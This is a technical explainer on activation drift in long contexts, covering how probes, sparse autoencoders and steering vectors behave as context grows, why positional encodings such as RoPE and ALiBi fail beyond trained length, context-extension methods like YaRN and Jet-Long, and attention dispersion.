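# Activation drift in long contexts and beyond trained sequence lengths

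## What is activation drift, and when is a long context unfamiliar to a model?

Activation drift is a change in the distribution of a language model's internal activations as the text before a token grows. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes to predict each token, a small piece of text. Researchers read these numbers to learn what a model represents, and sometimes alter them to change its behaviour. They usually build the tools for this on short texts, but chatbots and coding agents work with contexts of many thousands of words. Whether the tools still work on such long contexts depends on how much the activations have changed and what changed them.

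### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer reads from a running sum, one vector per token, and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. Each vector in it has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A token's activation at layer $\ell$ is its vector after that layer, written $h_t^{\ell}$ for the token at position $t$.

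Each layer has two parts. A feedforward block works on every token's vector separately. The attention block moves information between tokens, and it is the only route by which earlier text can affect a later token. It consists of several *heads* working in parallel. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly simplified here, a head computes a *query* vector $q_t$ for the current token, and a *key* $k_j$ and a *value* $v_j$ for every token up to and including it. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, the attention logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

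$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The head applies one more linear map to $o_t$ and adds the result to the residual stream. The denominator sums over all the tokens so far, so every new token gets some of the weight.

This formula doesn't depend on word order, except that a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. A *positional encoding* supplies the missing order information. Early transformers added a vector for each absolute position. *LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two later schemes that use the distance between tokens. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the dot product depends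 on how far apart the two tokens are. ALiBi lowers the logit by an amount that grows linearly with distance.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input and detects some property of the text or of the model's state. The simplest kind in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, multiplies each token's activation by a weight vector $w$ and averages the results over all $n$ tokens:

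$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j .$$

A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. Averaging is one possible *aggregation*, a rule for turning per-token scores into one score for the whole input.

Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. In the version described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), an encoder maps an activation $x$ to a much longer vector $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b))$, where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A decoder computes $\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b$, and training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Researchers try to interpret each entry of $z$ by looking at the texts on which it is active.

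*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes the vector from a pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, by subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's. Adding this vector to the residual stream during generation pushes the output towards the first prompt's property. One can reuse the same vector in any context, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that its effect on the output depends on the hidden state it is added to. A change in the hidden states can therefore change the vector's effect.

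### Drift as a difference between distributions

For a fixed layer and collection of texts, let $P_t$ be the distribution of activations at position $t$, and let $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the distribution in some reference set, such as short prompts. Activation drift is the difference between $P_t$ and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under a stated measure. The definition compares distributions because individual activations vary from token to token anyway. Activation drift is measured across positions in a text, whereas *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the similar phrase "representation drift" for the change in one token's vector from layer to layer.

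Some drift is unavoidable because a model can only use text before the current token by letting it change the activations. At the first position, an activation depends only on the token, so there are at most as many possible activations as entries in the vocabulary. By position 500, the same token can have a different activation for each text that might precede it. Without this variation, a model would resemble the "zero-layer" transformer of Elhage and colleagues, which embeds a token and predicts the next one directly. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

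The change is easy to measure at ordinary context lengths. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in two pretrained models, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the activations at a given position vary. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal constructed to be stationary. They also found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activations. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) tracked the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's hidden states, a measure of how varied they are, from the 1st to the 1,024th token. The entropy increased with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, later in deeper layers.

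Because of the levelling off, the argument about variety shows that activations at token 500 must differ from those at token 1, but not that activations at token 5,000 must differ from those at token 1,000. We can call drift at token 500 or token 5,000 a fault only if we also find that the model's predictions have got worse or that a tool's readings no longer track what they used to.

### Three measures that can disagree

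Work on drift often uses three quantities: the *norm* of an activation (its length), its *cosine similarity* with a reference vector (how closely the two directions agree, from −1 to 1), and its *projection* on a fixed direction such as a probe's weight vector. The table shows three ways a later activation might differ from a two-coordinate reference activation of (3, 40), with a probe that reads the first coordinate.

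| Activation | Norm | Cosine with the reference | Projection on the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 40), the reference | 40.1 | 1 | 3 |
| (6, 80) | 80.2 | 1 | 6 |
| (3, −40) | 40.1 | −0.99 | 3 |
| (−3, 40) | 40.1 | 0.99 | −3 |

The vector (6, 80) is twice as long as before but points in the same direction. This doubles the probe's score. The SAE of Gao and colleagues first scales every input to length one, so it encodes the same vector as before. The model's next block also normalises its input, as Ferrando and colleagues describe for modern transformers, so it computes nearly the same output, though that output is now smaller relative to the vector it is added to.

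When (3, 40) becomes (3, −40), the cosine suggests that the activation has almost completely reversed, but the probe's score has not changed. The opposite case, (−3, 40), is more worrying for anyone who relies on probes, because the norm and cosine barely change while the probe's score changes sign. The large second coordinate, which both vectors share, hides the change in the small one that the probe reads. Subtracting a common mean of (0, 40) removes this problem by leaving (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which have a cosine of −1. Lawson and colleagues subtract the dataset mean before they compute cosines between layers, to control for changes in norm.

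Whether any of these numbers is large depends on how much activations usually differ between texts. A shift of 6 along the probe's direction is large if activations from different texts usually differ by 0.5 in that direction, but small if they usually differ by 30. It therefore helps to divide a shift by the ordinary spread across texts, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) does for each coordinate separately.

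### Positions, token counts and content

A long context differs from a short one in several respects at once, and at least three of them can move activations.

One reason a long context can be unfamiliar is that it contains positions the model never saw in training. Every model has a *trained length*, the longest sequence in its training, including any later training to extend its context. Beyond that length, a positional encoding produces values that never occurred in training. With RoPE, these are rotations between query and key for distances larger than any in the training data. Han and colleagues tested Llama-2, which has a trained length of about 4,000 tokens, on scientific papers up to twice that long, and found that attention logits rose to substantially larger values past the limit. Positions are unseen only beyond the trained length, but the largest distances within it are rare in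 training, since a text of 4,096 tokens contains only one pair of tokens that are 4,095 apart.

The number of tokens also affects attention, because attention weights sum to one and more tokens have to share that total. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 100-token prompt would get half of the weight in a context of 200 tokens, a tenth at 1,000 and a hundredth at 10,000. Han and colleagues treat a number of tokens not seen in training as a separate reason why models fail past their trained length, but tokens share the weight from the second token of any text onward.

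Xiang measured the effect of attention dilution within the trained length. The experiment put the same human-written continuation after two different prompts and tracked the difference between the hidden states of the two runs, which could come only from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models beyond the first layers. At $\alpha = 0.6$, about 8% of the original difference remains when the context is 64 times as long. Adding a bias to the prompt's attention logits, just enough to cancel the dilution, stopped the decay early in training, which is fairly direct evidence that competition for attention causes the decay at that stage. These results call for some caution because the paper is a preprint by a single researcher and the theorem in its title gives no useful bound at the lengths tested. In trained models,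 the exponent also depended on the continuation text, so the number of tokens is probably not the only factor, even within the trained length.

The text's content can also change what the model is doing, at any length. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 3, Google's open model family, that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They fitted the direction with no other text in the context, then inserted an exchange announcing "opposite day", followed by two example questions with inverted answers. After those three turns, non-factual answers lay further along the "factual" direction than factual ones.

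That context is tiny, so unseen positions can't be the cause. The same paper gives a cleaner argument using longer role-play conversations and a direction fitted to be robust to the opposite-day trick. Answers to basic science questions roughly kept their places along that direction, while answers to questions on the conversation's topic inverted. Both sets of questions followed the same text, so neither position nor the number of tokens can explain why only one set inverted.

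These causes occur together in a real conversation, which adds positions, tokens and content at the same time, so a plot of an activation statistic against position mixes their effects. One way to keep content nearly constant is to feed the model repeated tokens, as *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) does when it compares one model's hidden states before and after training to extend its context.

### Unfamiliar to the model, or only to the tool

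"Off-distribution" means unlike the training data, which for an activation can be either the model's training data or the data used to fit a tool. An activation is off-distribution for the model if nothing like it occurred during the model's training, so later layers have to process inputs they were not trained to handle. It is off-distribution for a tool if nothing like it was in the sample researchers used to fit the tool.

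A long context can be unfamiliar to a recurrent model, which carries a state forward from token to token instead of attending to all earlier ones, because the state's values are distributed differently than in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) reports that in one released model the spread of these values increased beyond the training context length, and attributes the model's failure there to this shift. A training change that kept the distribution stable fixed the failure. According to the same paper, large values are harmless as long as their distribution doesn't change much beyond the training context length.

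A long text does not necessarily cause activation drift, even past the trained length. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (Han and Ji, 2025) argues that techniques for running transformers on longer inputs without retraining work because attention outputs stay within their training-time distribution. One such technique, LM-Infinite, caps the token distances used in attention. In its basic form, it also restricts attention to the first few tokens and a recent window, with the drawback that the model ignores most of the middle of the text.

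Contexts can become unfamiliar to interpretability tools at far shorter lengths than to the model itself. Gao and colleagues used a context of 64 tokens in all their experiments, including those on GPT-4. Suppose someone uses an SAE trained this way to read a model like the one in *Short Data, Long Context*, whose later training used sequences of 128,000 tokens. At token 10,000, the model is well within its trained length, but the SAE's training set contains no activations from beyond position 64. Good predictions by the model at that point are not evidence that the SAE works there. Checking the SAE requires a measure of its own performance, such as the fraction of variance unexplained that Lawson and colleagues report, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Probes can fail in the same way. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short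 inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash generalised poorly to long inputs.

Reconstruction error and similar checks can still miss a change in what an activation means. The opposite-day experiment suggests that a probe's scores may stay within their short-prompt range even though their relation to the truth has reversed. Each activation would then look ordinary, and you could detect the error only by comparing the scores with known correct answers at that point in the context.

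## Why do positional encodings fail beyond the trained length?

Positional encodings differ in how badly they fail beyond the trained length. RoPE matters most in practice because most open-weight models now use it (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Jet-Long*).

### Learned tables, linear penalties and no encoding at all

Models that learn a vector for each absolute position keep these vectors in a table. With a trained length of 4,096, the table has 4,096 rows, so it has no vector for token 4,097. An added row would hold arbitrary values until further training set them.

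ALiBi subtracts a penalty of $m(t-j)$ from the logit between tokens $t$ and $j$, where $m$ is a fixed slope. This penalty is defined at any distance, so ALiBi needs no position table that could run out of entries. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit ALiBi with better extrapolation, but it does not extrapolate reliably. Han and colleagues tested MPT-7B, an ALiBi model whose trained length they give as 4K tokens. Its perplexity on scientific papers (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) rose from 5.5 at 2K tokens to about 1,100 at 8K. The perplexity of Llama-2, which uses RoPE, rose from 3.8 at 4K to about 8,500 at 8K.

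A transformer can also work without a positional encoding. The first token attends only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on, which gives the model some information about order. Han and colleagues cite a proof that a single attention layer can encode absolute positions this way. Such a model has no unseen angles or penalties, and according to Tang and colleagues it beats explicit encodings on tests of length generalisation. Its attention still has to spread over more tokens as the text grows.

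### How RoPE makes attention depend on distance

A query or key with $d$ coordinates gives RoPE $d/2$ pairs to rotate, numbered from $m = 0$. For the token at position $t$, pair $m$ turns by the angle $t\theta_m$, with

$$\theta_m = b^{-2m/d},$$

where $b$ is a constant called the base. Let $q$ and $k$ be the two-coordinate pieces of a query at position $t$ and a key at position $j$, and let $R(\alpha)$ be a rotation by $\alpha$. Before the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the pair contributes

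$$\big(R(t\theta_m)\,q\big)^{\top} R(j\theta_m)\,k \;=\; q^{\top} R\big((j-t)\theta_m\big)\,k \;=\; \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\big(\phi + (t-j)\theta_m\big)$$

to the attention logit, where $\phi$ is the angle from the key to the query before rotation. The first step works because transposing a rotation reverses it and because successive rotations add up. Only the distance $t-j$ is left. For the same query and key, tokens 10 and 20 interact exactly as tokens 20,010 and 20,020 do.

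With RoPE, therefore, only a long distance between two tokens can produce an angle unseen in training; a high position alone cannot. But absolute position can still affect the queries and keys, because the model computes them from the residual stream, which can carry traces of it under any encoding.

### A worked example

Llama-2 has 128 coordinates per attention head, a base of 10,000 and a trained length of 4,096 tokens. The coordinates form 64 pairs, and pair $m$ turns by $10^{-m/16}$ radians per token. Pair 0 completes a turn about every 6.3 tokens, or about 650 turns over the trained length. Pair 45 needs about 4,080 tokens for one turn, just under the trained length, and pair 46 needs about 4,710. Pairs 0 to 45 therefore pass through every angle during training, while pairs 46 to 63 cover only part of the circle. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) derive the same boundary for Llama-2 in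 *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, where only the first 92 of its 128 coordinates complete a full period in training.

The slowest pair, number 63, rotates only 0.47 radians over a distance of 4,096 tokens, so its cosine stays between 1 and about 0.89. At 32,768 tokens, the angle is 3.8 radians and the cosine is about −0.80. If a query and a key point the same way in this pair ($\phi = 0$), the match raises the logit at every distance seen in training but lowers it by nearly as much at 32,768 tokens.

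Some pairs change sign at much shorter distances. The cosine for pair 55 is about 0.07 at the longest distance seen in training and turns negative at about 4,300, just past that limit.

The damage also depends on how much these pairs contribute to the logit, since each cosine is multiplied by $\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert$ for its pair. Karypis and colleagues cite earlier findings that, in trained models, the length of queries and keys is concentrated in the slowest pairs. The proposed reason is that a pair that hardly rotates can match tokens by meaning at any distance. If so, content matching relies most on the pairs whose rotations leave their trained range.

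### Do the slow pairs really cause the failure?

Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the base and fine-tuning Llama-2 at its original length. A base of 500 makes every pair rotate faster, so that even the slowest completes a turn in about 2,850 tokens and every angle occurs during fine-tuning. Perplexity then rose only gently with length, with no sharp break, and the model extrapolated beyond 48K tokens. Much larger bases helped too, but for a different reason: slower pairs take longer to reach new angles. In that case there was a clear limit, which the paper places at

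$$T = 2\pi\,\beta^{92/128}$$

for a new base $\beta$. This is the distance at which pair 46, the first one with incomplete training, would finish a turn at its new speed. For a base of 1,000,000 the formula gives about 129,000 tokens, and in the experiments bases above 600,000 did carry the model past 100K. The original value of 10,000 was the worst base they tried.

Unseen angles are probably a large part of the problem, since both changes help. Liu and colleagues also split the attention scores of the models with larger bases into two parts. The part from the first 92 coordinates stayed fairly stable across distances, while the part from the last 36 varied strongly.

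The experiments of Karypis and colleagues are even more direct, although they use a modified encoding, LeRoPE, in which the rotation speeds are trainable. In models of up to 2.5 billion parameters with a trained length of 2,048, training slowed the slowest pairs until they almost stopped rotating. A single pair came to carry most of the positional signal, and in the largest model it completed a turn in about 4,170 tokens, roughly twice the trained length. Its contribution to the logit was negative or near zero at all the trained distances, where it penalized far-away tokens. Just past the trained length, the contribution became positive and raised the logits of those tokens instead.

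Without correction, these models degraded more sharply on long inputs than ordinary RoPE models did. Slowing down only that pair prevented the explosion in perplexity. Ordinary RoPE models of the same size spread their positional signal over several pairs, so no single pair causes their degradation.

LeRoPE's benefit within the trained length is small but consistent. At the largest scale, ordinary RoPE needs 3.4% more computation than LeRoPE to reach the same loss.

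### LM-Infinite: keep every distance within the trained range

Han and colleagues based their 2023 method, LM-Infinite, on three factors they blame for the failure: unseen distances, unseen token counts, and the loss of the first few tokens' distinctive activations when a simple sliding window drops those tokens.

For the factor of unseen distances, the paper offers a theorem. Write $w(q,k,d)$ for the logit between a query and a key at distance $d$. Suppose that the logits separate the distances up to $n$ into $\alpha(n)$ groups, where two groups count as separate if their logits differ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ (measured as an average squared difference). Let $r$ be a measure of how complex the logit can be as a function of its inputs. Then

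$$\sup_{q,k,\,d\le n} |w(q,k,d)| \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\alpha(n)}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{2r}} \frac{\epsilon}{4e}.$$

Only a finite number of clearly different functions of limited complexity fit between two fixed bounds. For the encoding to distinguish ever more distances, the bounds must move apart, so the logits must grow.

The theorem assumes that $\alpha(n)$ grows without limit, so its application to RoPE is doubtful. A rotation does not change a vector's length, so a RoPE logit can never exceed $\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert$, however far apart the tokens are. If queries and keys have limited length, RoPE can therefore separate only a limited number of groups of distances, and the theorem does not imply that its logits explode. The theorem fits ALiBi much better, since ALiBi's penalty grows without limit. The rise in logits that Han and colleagues measured in Llama-2 probably has other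 causes. Contributions from slow pairs that cancelled one another within the trained length can add up beyond it, and the queries and keys may also change once earlier layers malfunction.

LM-Infinite's mask lets each token attend only to the first few tokens and a recent window as long as the trained length $L$. The method also replaces the distance $d$ between tokens with $\min(d, L)$. This cap affects only the first few tokens, because the other visible tokens are already within $L$.

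An ablation on the first LLaMA model, with a trained length of 2K tokens, shows that both the mask and the ceiling are necessary. With the mask alone, the loss exploded right after the trained length, even though the only unseen distances left were those to a handful of tokens at the start. With the ceiling alone, no distance was new, but the loss still climbed steadily as the number of tokens grew. Removing the first tokens from the mask also greatly increased the loss. At 16K tokens, the average loss was 6.43 without them and 1.03 with just one.

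With both changes, Llama-2's perplexity at 8K fell from about 8,500 to 3.3, and its loss stayed low on a sequence of 200 million tokens. The 200-million-token result is less impressive than it sounds, because no token attends directly to more than about 4,100 others. For tasks that need information from the middle of a text, Han and colleagues let each head in the upper layers also attend to the five middle tokens with the highest logits, as if they were 2,048 tokens away. Llama-2's chat version then found a passkey hidden in a 16K-token text 79% of the time. Cutting the text to its last 4K tokens gave 27%, and the unmodified model never found the passkey.

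### Interpolation, NTK-style scaling and YaRN

Most extension methods leave every token visible and slow the rotations down instead. Suppose we want to extend the context of the model in the worked example from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, a factor of 8.

*Position interpolation* divides every position by 8. At a distance of 32,768 the slowest pair is back at 0.47 radians, and no pair exceeds its largest trained angle. But interpolation also slows the 46 pairs that didn't need slowing. The fastest pair now turns by 0.125 radians per token instead of 1, so neighbouring tokens are much harder to tell apart by position. Most distances also become fractions, which never occurred in training.

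*NTK-style scaling* raises the base so that the slowest pair slows down by the full factor of 8 and the fastest pair keeps its speed. In the example, the new base is about 82,700, and pair $m$ slows down by a factor of $8^{m/63}$. This preserves local order, but the pairs in between slow down by less than a factor of 8, so many still reach angles they never reached in training. Pair 55 reaches 1.95 radians at 32,768 tokens, and its cosine there, −0.37, never occurred in training.

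*YaRN* slows each pair's rotation by an amount that depends on how many turns the pair completes in training. In the version that Karypis and colleagues describe, pairs that complete fewer than one turn slow down by the full factor, pairs that complete more than 32 turns keep their speed, and the rest fall in between on a linear scale. In the example, pairs 0 to 20 keep their speed and pairs 46 to 63 slow down by the full factor. YaRN also multiplies the attention logits by $(0.1\ln 8 + 1)^2$, or about 1.46, because attention flattens over more tokens.

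| Angle in radians | No extension | Interpolation | NTK-style | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 0, from one token to the next | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair 55, at 32,768 tokens (trained up to 1.50) | 11.97 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 1.50 |
| Pair 63, at 32,768 tokens (trained up to 0.47) | 3.78 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In theory YaRN looks best, and with further training it does beat plain interpolation. In *Beyond Real*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) took small models with a trained length of 4K, continued training them at 32K, and tested them on RULER, a benchmark of 13 retrieval, tracking and question-answering tasks. Their 776-million-parameter RoPE model scored about the same at 4K with either method (37.8 with interpolation and 37.6 with YaRN), but at 32K it scored 13.4 with interpolation and 27.5 with YaRN. The comparison is imperfect because they used a factor of 8 for interpolation and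 32 for YaRN.

A drawback of using YaRN without further training is that its fixed factor changes the rotations on every input, including those short enough not to need it. Tang and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which has a native context of 256K tokens. At 256K, the model scored 74.7 on RULER unmodified and 62.2 with YaRN, but at a million tokens it scored 26.8 unmodified and 57.7 with YaRN. A dynamic version of NTK-style scaling, which raises the base only as the text grows, avoided the loss at 256K (74.9) but did a little worse than YaRN at a million (53.0).

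### Reusing trained distances

Jet-Long, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, uses only whole-number distances that occurred in training. Within the most recent 2,048 tokens, it uses the true distances. Further back, it replaces each position $x$ with $\lfloor x/G \rfloor$, where $G$ is the length of the text divided by the trained length, rounded up. In the worked example, a text of 32,768 tokens has $G = 8$, so blocks of eight tokens share a position and two tokens 20,000 apart get a distance of about 2,500. For texts within the trained length, $G = 1$ and the model is identical to the original.

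When distant tokens in a block share a position, RoPE no longer encodes their order within the block. This trade-off seems worthwhile in most cases. When Tang and colleagues replaced the shared positions with YaRN-style interpolation in the distant part only, the average RULER score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell by 7.0 points at 64K tokens and 4.3 at 128K. Interpolation still scored higher on four of the 13 tasks at 128K, possibly because it preserves fine differences in position. Exact distances between nearby tokens are essential, however, as RULER scores fell below 5 without a local window.

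Jet-Long performed best of the methods tested at the longest lengths. Llama-3-8B, which was trained at a length of 8K, scored 0 on RULER at 128K without extension, 31.9 with the best competing method and 43.9 with Jet-Long. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 64.0 at a million tokens with Jet-Long and 57.7 with YaRN, but the Jet-Long score was about 11 points lower than at 256K.

### Changing the encoding before training

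Other recent work builds models with encodings that should extrapolate better from the start. RoPE++ (Liu et al., 2025) gives each attention head a partner that uses the same query rotated by a quarter turn. Where the original head multiplies a product of query and key coordinates by a cosine, its partner multiplies it by a sine, and vice versa. Together, the two heads expose the same weights to the full range of positive and negative values after half a turn instead of a full turn. In the worked example, 50 pairs would meet this condition instead of 46.

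That gain in coverage is modest, and so are the results beyond the trained length. After training at 32K, the 776-million-parameter model scored 10.9 on RULER at 64K with RoPE++, compared with 10.4 with ordinary RoPE. Both versions had scored more than 21 at 32K, so both lost about half their score. The difference was larger for the 376-million-parameter model, which scored 9.0 at 64K with RoPE++ and 5.5 with ordinary RoPE. These figures are for the version of RoPE++ with twice as many attention heads, so some of the advantage may come from the additional computation.

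*Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (Huo and Li, 2026) makes the rotation angles repeat. Most layers attend only to a sliding window of 256 tokens and replace the position $t$ with $t \bmod 256$. With ordinary rotation speeds, this creates errors between tokens on opposite sides of a point where the position resets to 0, so a second version chooses speeds at which every pair of dimensions completes a whole number of turns in 256 tokens. The remaining layers attend to the whole text and have no positional encoding.

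Small eight-layer models were trained on sequences of 768 tokens and tested at 16K. On held-out text, perplexity was 62.9 with ordinary RoPE, 20.7 with YaRN and 7.15 with the second periodic version. The periodic models also identified a hidden passkey from eight candidates at least 99% of the time, while ordinary RoPE was close to chance. However, perplexity was still 113 on a novel that was not in the training data.

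Huo and Li attribute the failure of ordinary RoPE to angles that never occurred in training. This is puzzling because, by their own derivation, RoPE's logits depend only on distance. Training on 768 tokens already covers every distance in a 256-token window, so the window layers should work as well at position 16,000 as at position 500. Numerical precision might play a part, or the layers with global attention might have learned something different alongside each encoding. The results are good evidence that this combination of layers can extrapolate, but they only weakly support Huo and Li's explanation.

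Leaving positional encoding out of some layers has moved beyond small experiments. Tang and colleagues list NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 among the open-weight models that do it. This model mixes attention with recurrent layers, which process tokens in order and so can supply the missing position information. Partial RoPE applies the same idea within a layer by removing the rotation from the slowest pairs, so those pairs can't reach an unseen angle. LeRoPE's training moved in this direction although this wasn't specified.

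### What extension restores

All these methods can bring the rotation angles back into the trained range, or close to it, and perplexity then usually recovers. On a collection of books, the smallest Qwen3 model that Tang and colleagues tested had a perplexity of 71.0 at 128K tokens without extension and 11.4 with Jet-Long. Retrieval recovers less completely, as the million-token scores show.

Even when a method uses only angles seen in training, the hidden states may still differ from those in training, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. Attention still has to cover more tokens than it did in training, unless a mask limits their number, and none of these methods changes what the text is about. By the definition used here, extension without retraining does not change the trained length, but continued training at 32K, as in the experiments of *Beyond Real*, increases it.

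Extension can cause activation drift in short texts too. YaRN with a fixed factor changes the attention logits at every length, so the same 100-token prompt will generally produce different activations with and without it. A probe fitted on the original model may therefore be inaccurate even on short prompts. Dynamic methods avoid this for short prompts, but changing the setting during generation can leave earlier activations out of date. When Jet-Long's $G$ goes from 1 to 2, the model reinterprets the positions of earlier tokens but keeps the activations it computed for them under the old setting. Processing the same text afresh would give somewhat different activations. Studies of drift in an extended model should therefore collect the short reference prompts with the same extension settings, and record whether the model read the long text in one pass or generated it step by step.

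## What happens to attention as the number of tokens grows?

*Attention dispersion* is the spreading of attention weight over more tokens as a text grows. It can happen even when every rotation angle stays within its trained range. A token that gets nearly all of a head's weight in a 1,000-token text can get almost none in a 1,000,000-token text, even though its logit is the same.

### One strong match among many tokens

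Suppose one token's logit exceeds those of the other $n-1$ tokens, which are all equal, by a gap $g$. If the common logit is $c$, the softmax gives the stronger token a weight of

$$a = \frac{e^{c+g}}{e^{c+g} + (n-1)e^{c}} = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}.$$

If a token's attention logit is 10 higher than that of every other token, it gets about 22,000 times as much weight as each of them. This gives it most of the total weight when there are 999 other tokens, but not when there are 999,999.

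| Tokens | Weight with a gap of 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 12.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.9 |

The last column follows from rewriting the formula as $\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = g - \ln(n-1)$. Having ten times as many tokens lowers the strong token's weight as much as shrinking the gap by 2.3. A falling weight can therefore come from more competitors or from a smaller gap, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. For this reason, *SharpDraft* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up long generations, separates the number of keys from the score contrast between the top keys and the rest.

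In real contexts, competing tokens have different logits, so a few near matches can take more attention than a lot of irrelevant text. A token whose logit is 1 below the top gets as much weight as about 8,100 tokens whose logits are 10 below the top.

### The dispersion theorem and its assumptions

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dispersion is unavoidable if logits are bounded. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the logits, and let $\theta$ be the *temperature*, a positive constant that divides every logit before the softmax. Then every token's weight satisfies

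$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

The upper bound comes from using the highest possible logit for one token in the numerator and the lowest possible logit for every token in the denominator. Both bounds shrink like $1/n$, so no single token can keep a fixed share of attention as the text grows.

The main theorem shows that transformers meet the condition on logits. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of input vectors. Continuous feedforward blocks map bounded sets to bounded sets, and attention only averages vectors, so queries and keys stay within fixed limits at any length. This also holds with RoPE.

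Dispersion eventually causes errors in tasks where the answer depends on one item. For example, suppose a single head has to identify the maximum of a list with one large number followed by $n-1$ copies of a smaller one. Once the weight on the large number falls below the computer's rounding precision, the head's output is the same as for a list containing only the smaller number, so the model must get one of the two lists wrong.

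There are several ways out of the theorem:

- The temperature can fall as the text grows, since the proof holds it constant.
- A head can attend only to a local window or to the $k$ tokens with the highest logits. *DashAttention* (2026) points out that the entropy of attention weights, which is $\ln n$ when they are uniform, can't exceed $\ln k$ in the second case.
- Linear and sigmoid attention don't force the weights to sum to one, though Veličković and colleagues warn that ranking items becomes harder with them.
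- ALiBi's unlimited penalties break the condition on logits. Recent tokens keep their weight however long the text is, but distant ones lose theirs even faster.

The theorem also does not give the length at which dispersion starts to matter. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest logits in two Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the spread averaged 5.7 across heads, with a maximum of 14.8. At a spread of 5.7, no token can get more than about 7% of the attention weight at that length. At 14.8, a token could in principle keep 72% of the weight among a million tokens. Dispersion at practical lengths therefore varies by head, and some heads may never be affected.

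The theorem also does not rule out good performance on longer texts in general. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) prove that an idealised form of attention generalises to longer sequences when each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens and those tokens are close enough together. In their synthetic tasks, generalisation improved when predictions depended on fewer tokens. Dispersion should eventually cause failures on such tasks, but this may happen only at lengths far beyond those anyone uses.

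### Why averaging shrinks the variance of attention outputs

Dispersion also changes the distribution of what a head writes into the residual stream. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly, and one coordinate of the value vectors varies independently from token to token with variance $\sigma^2$. The head outputs the average, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(o) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

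With 100 times as many tokens, the output's standard deviation is a tenth as large. For weights that don't depend on the values, the variance is $\sigma^2 \sum_j a_j^2$, so a head that concentrates on one token avoids this shrinkage only while it stays concentrated. The head in the table above keeps 96% of the standard deviation at 1,000 tokens and 2% at a million.

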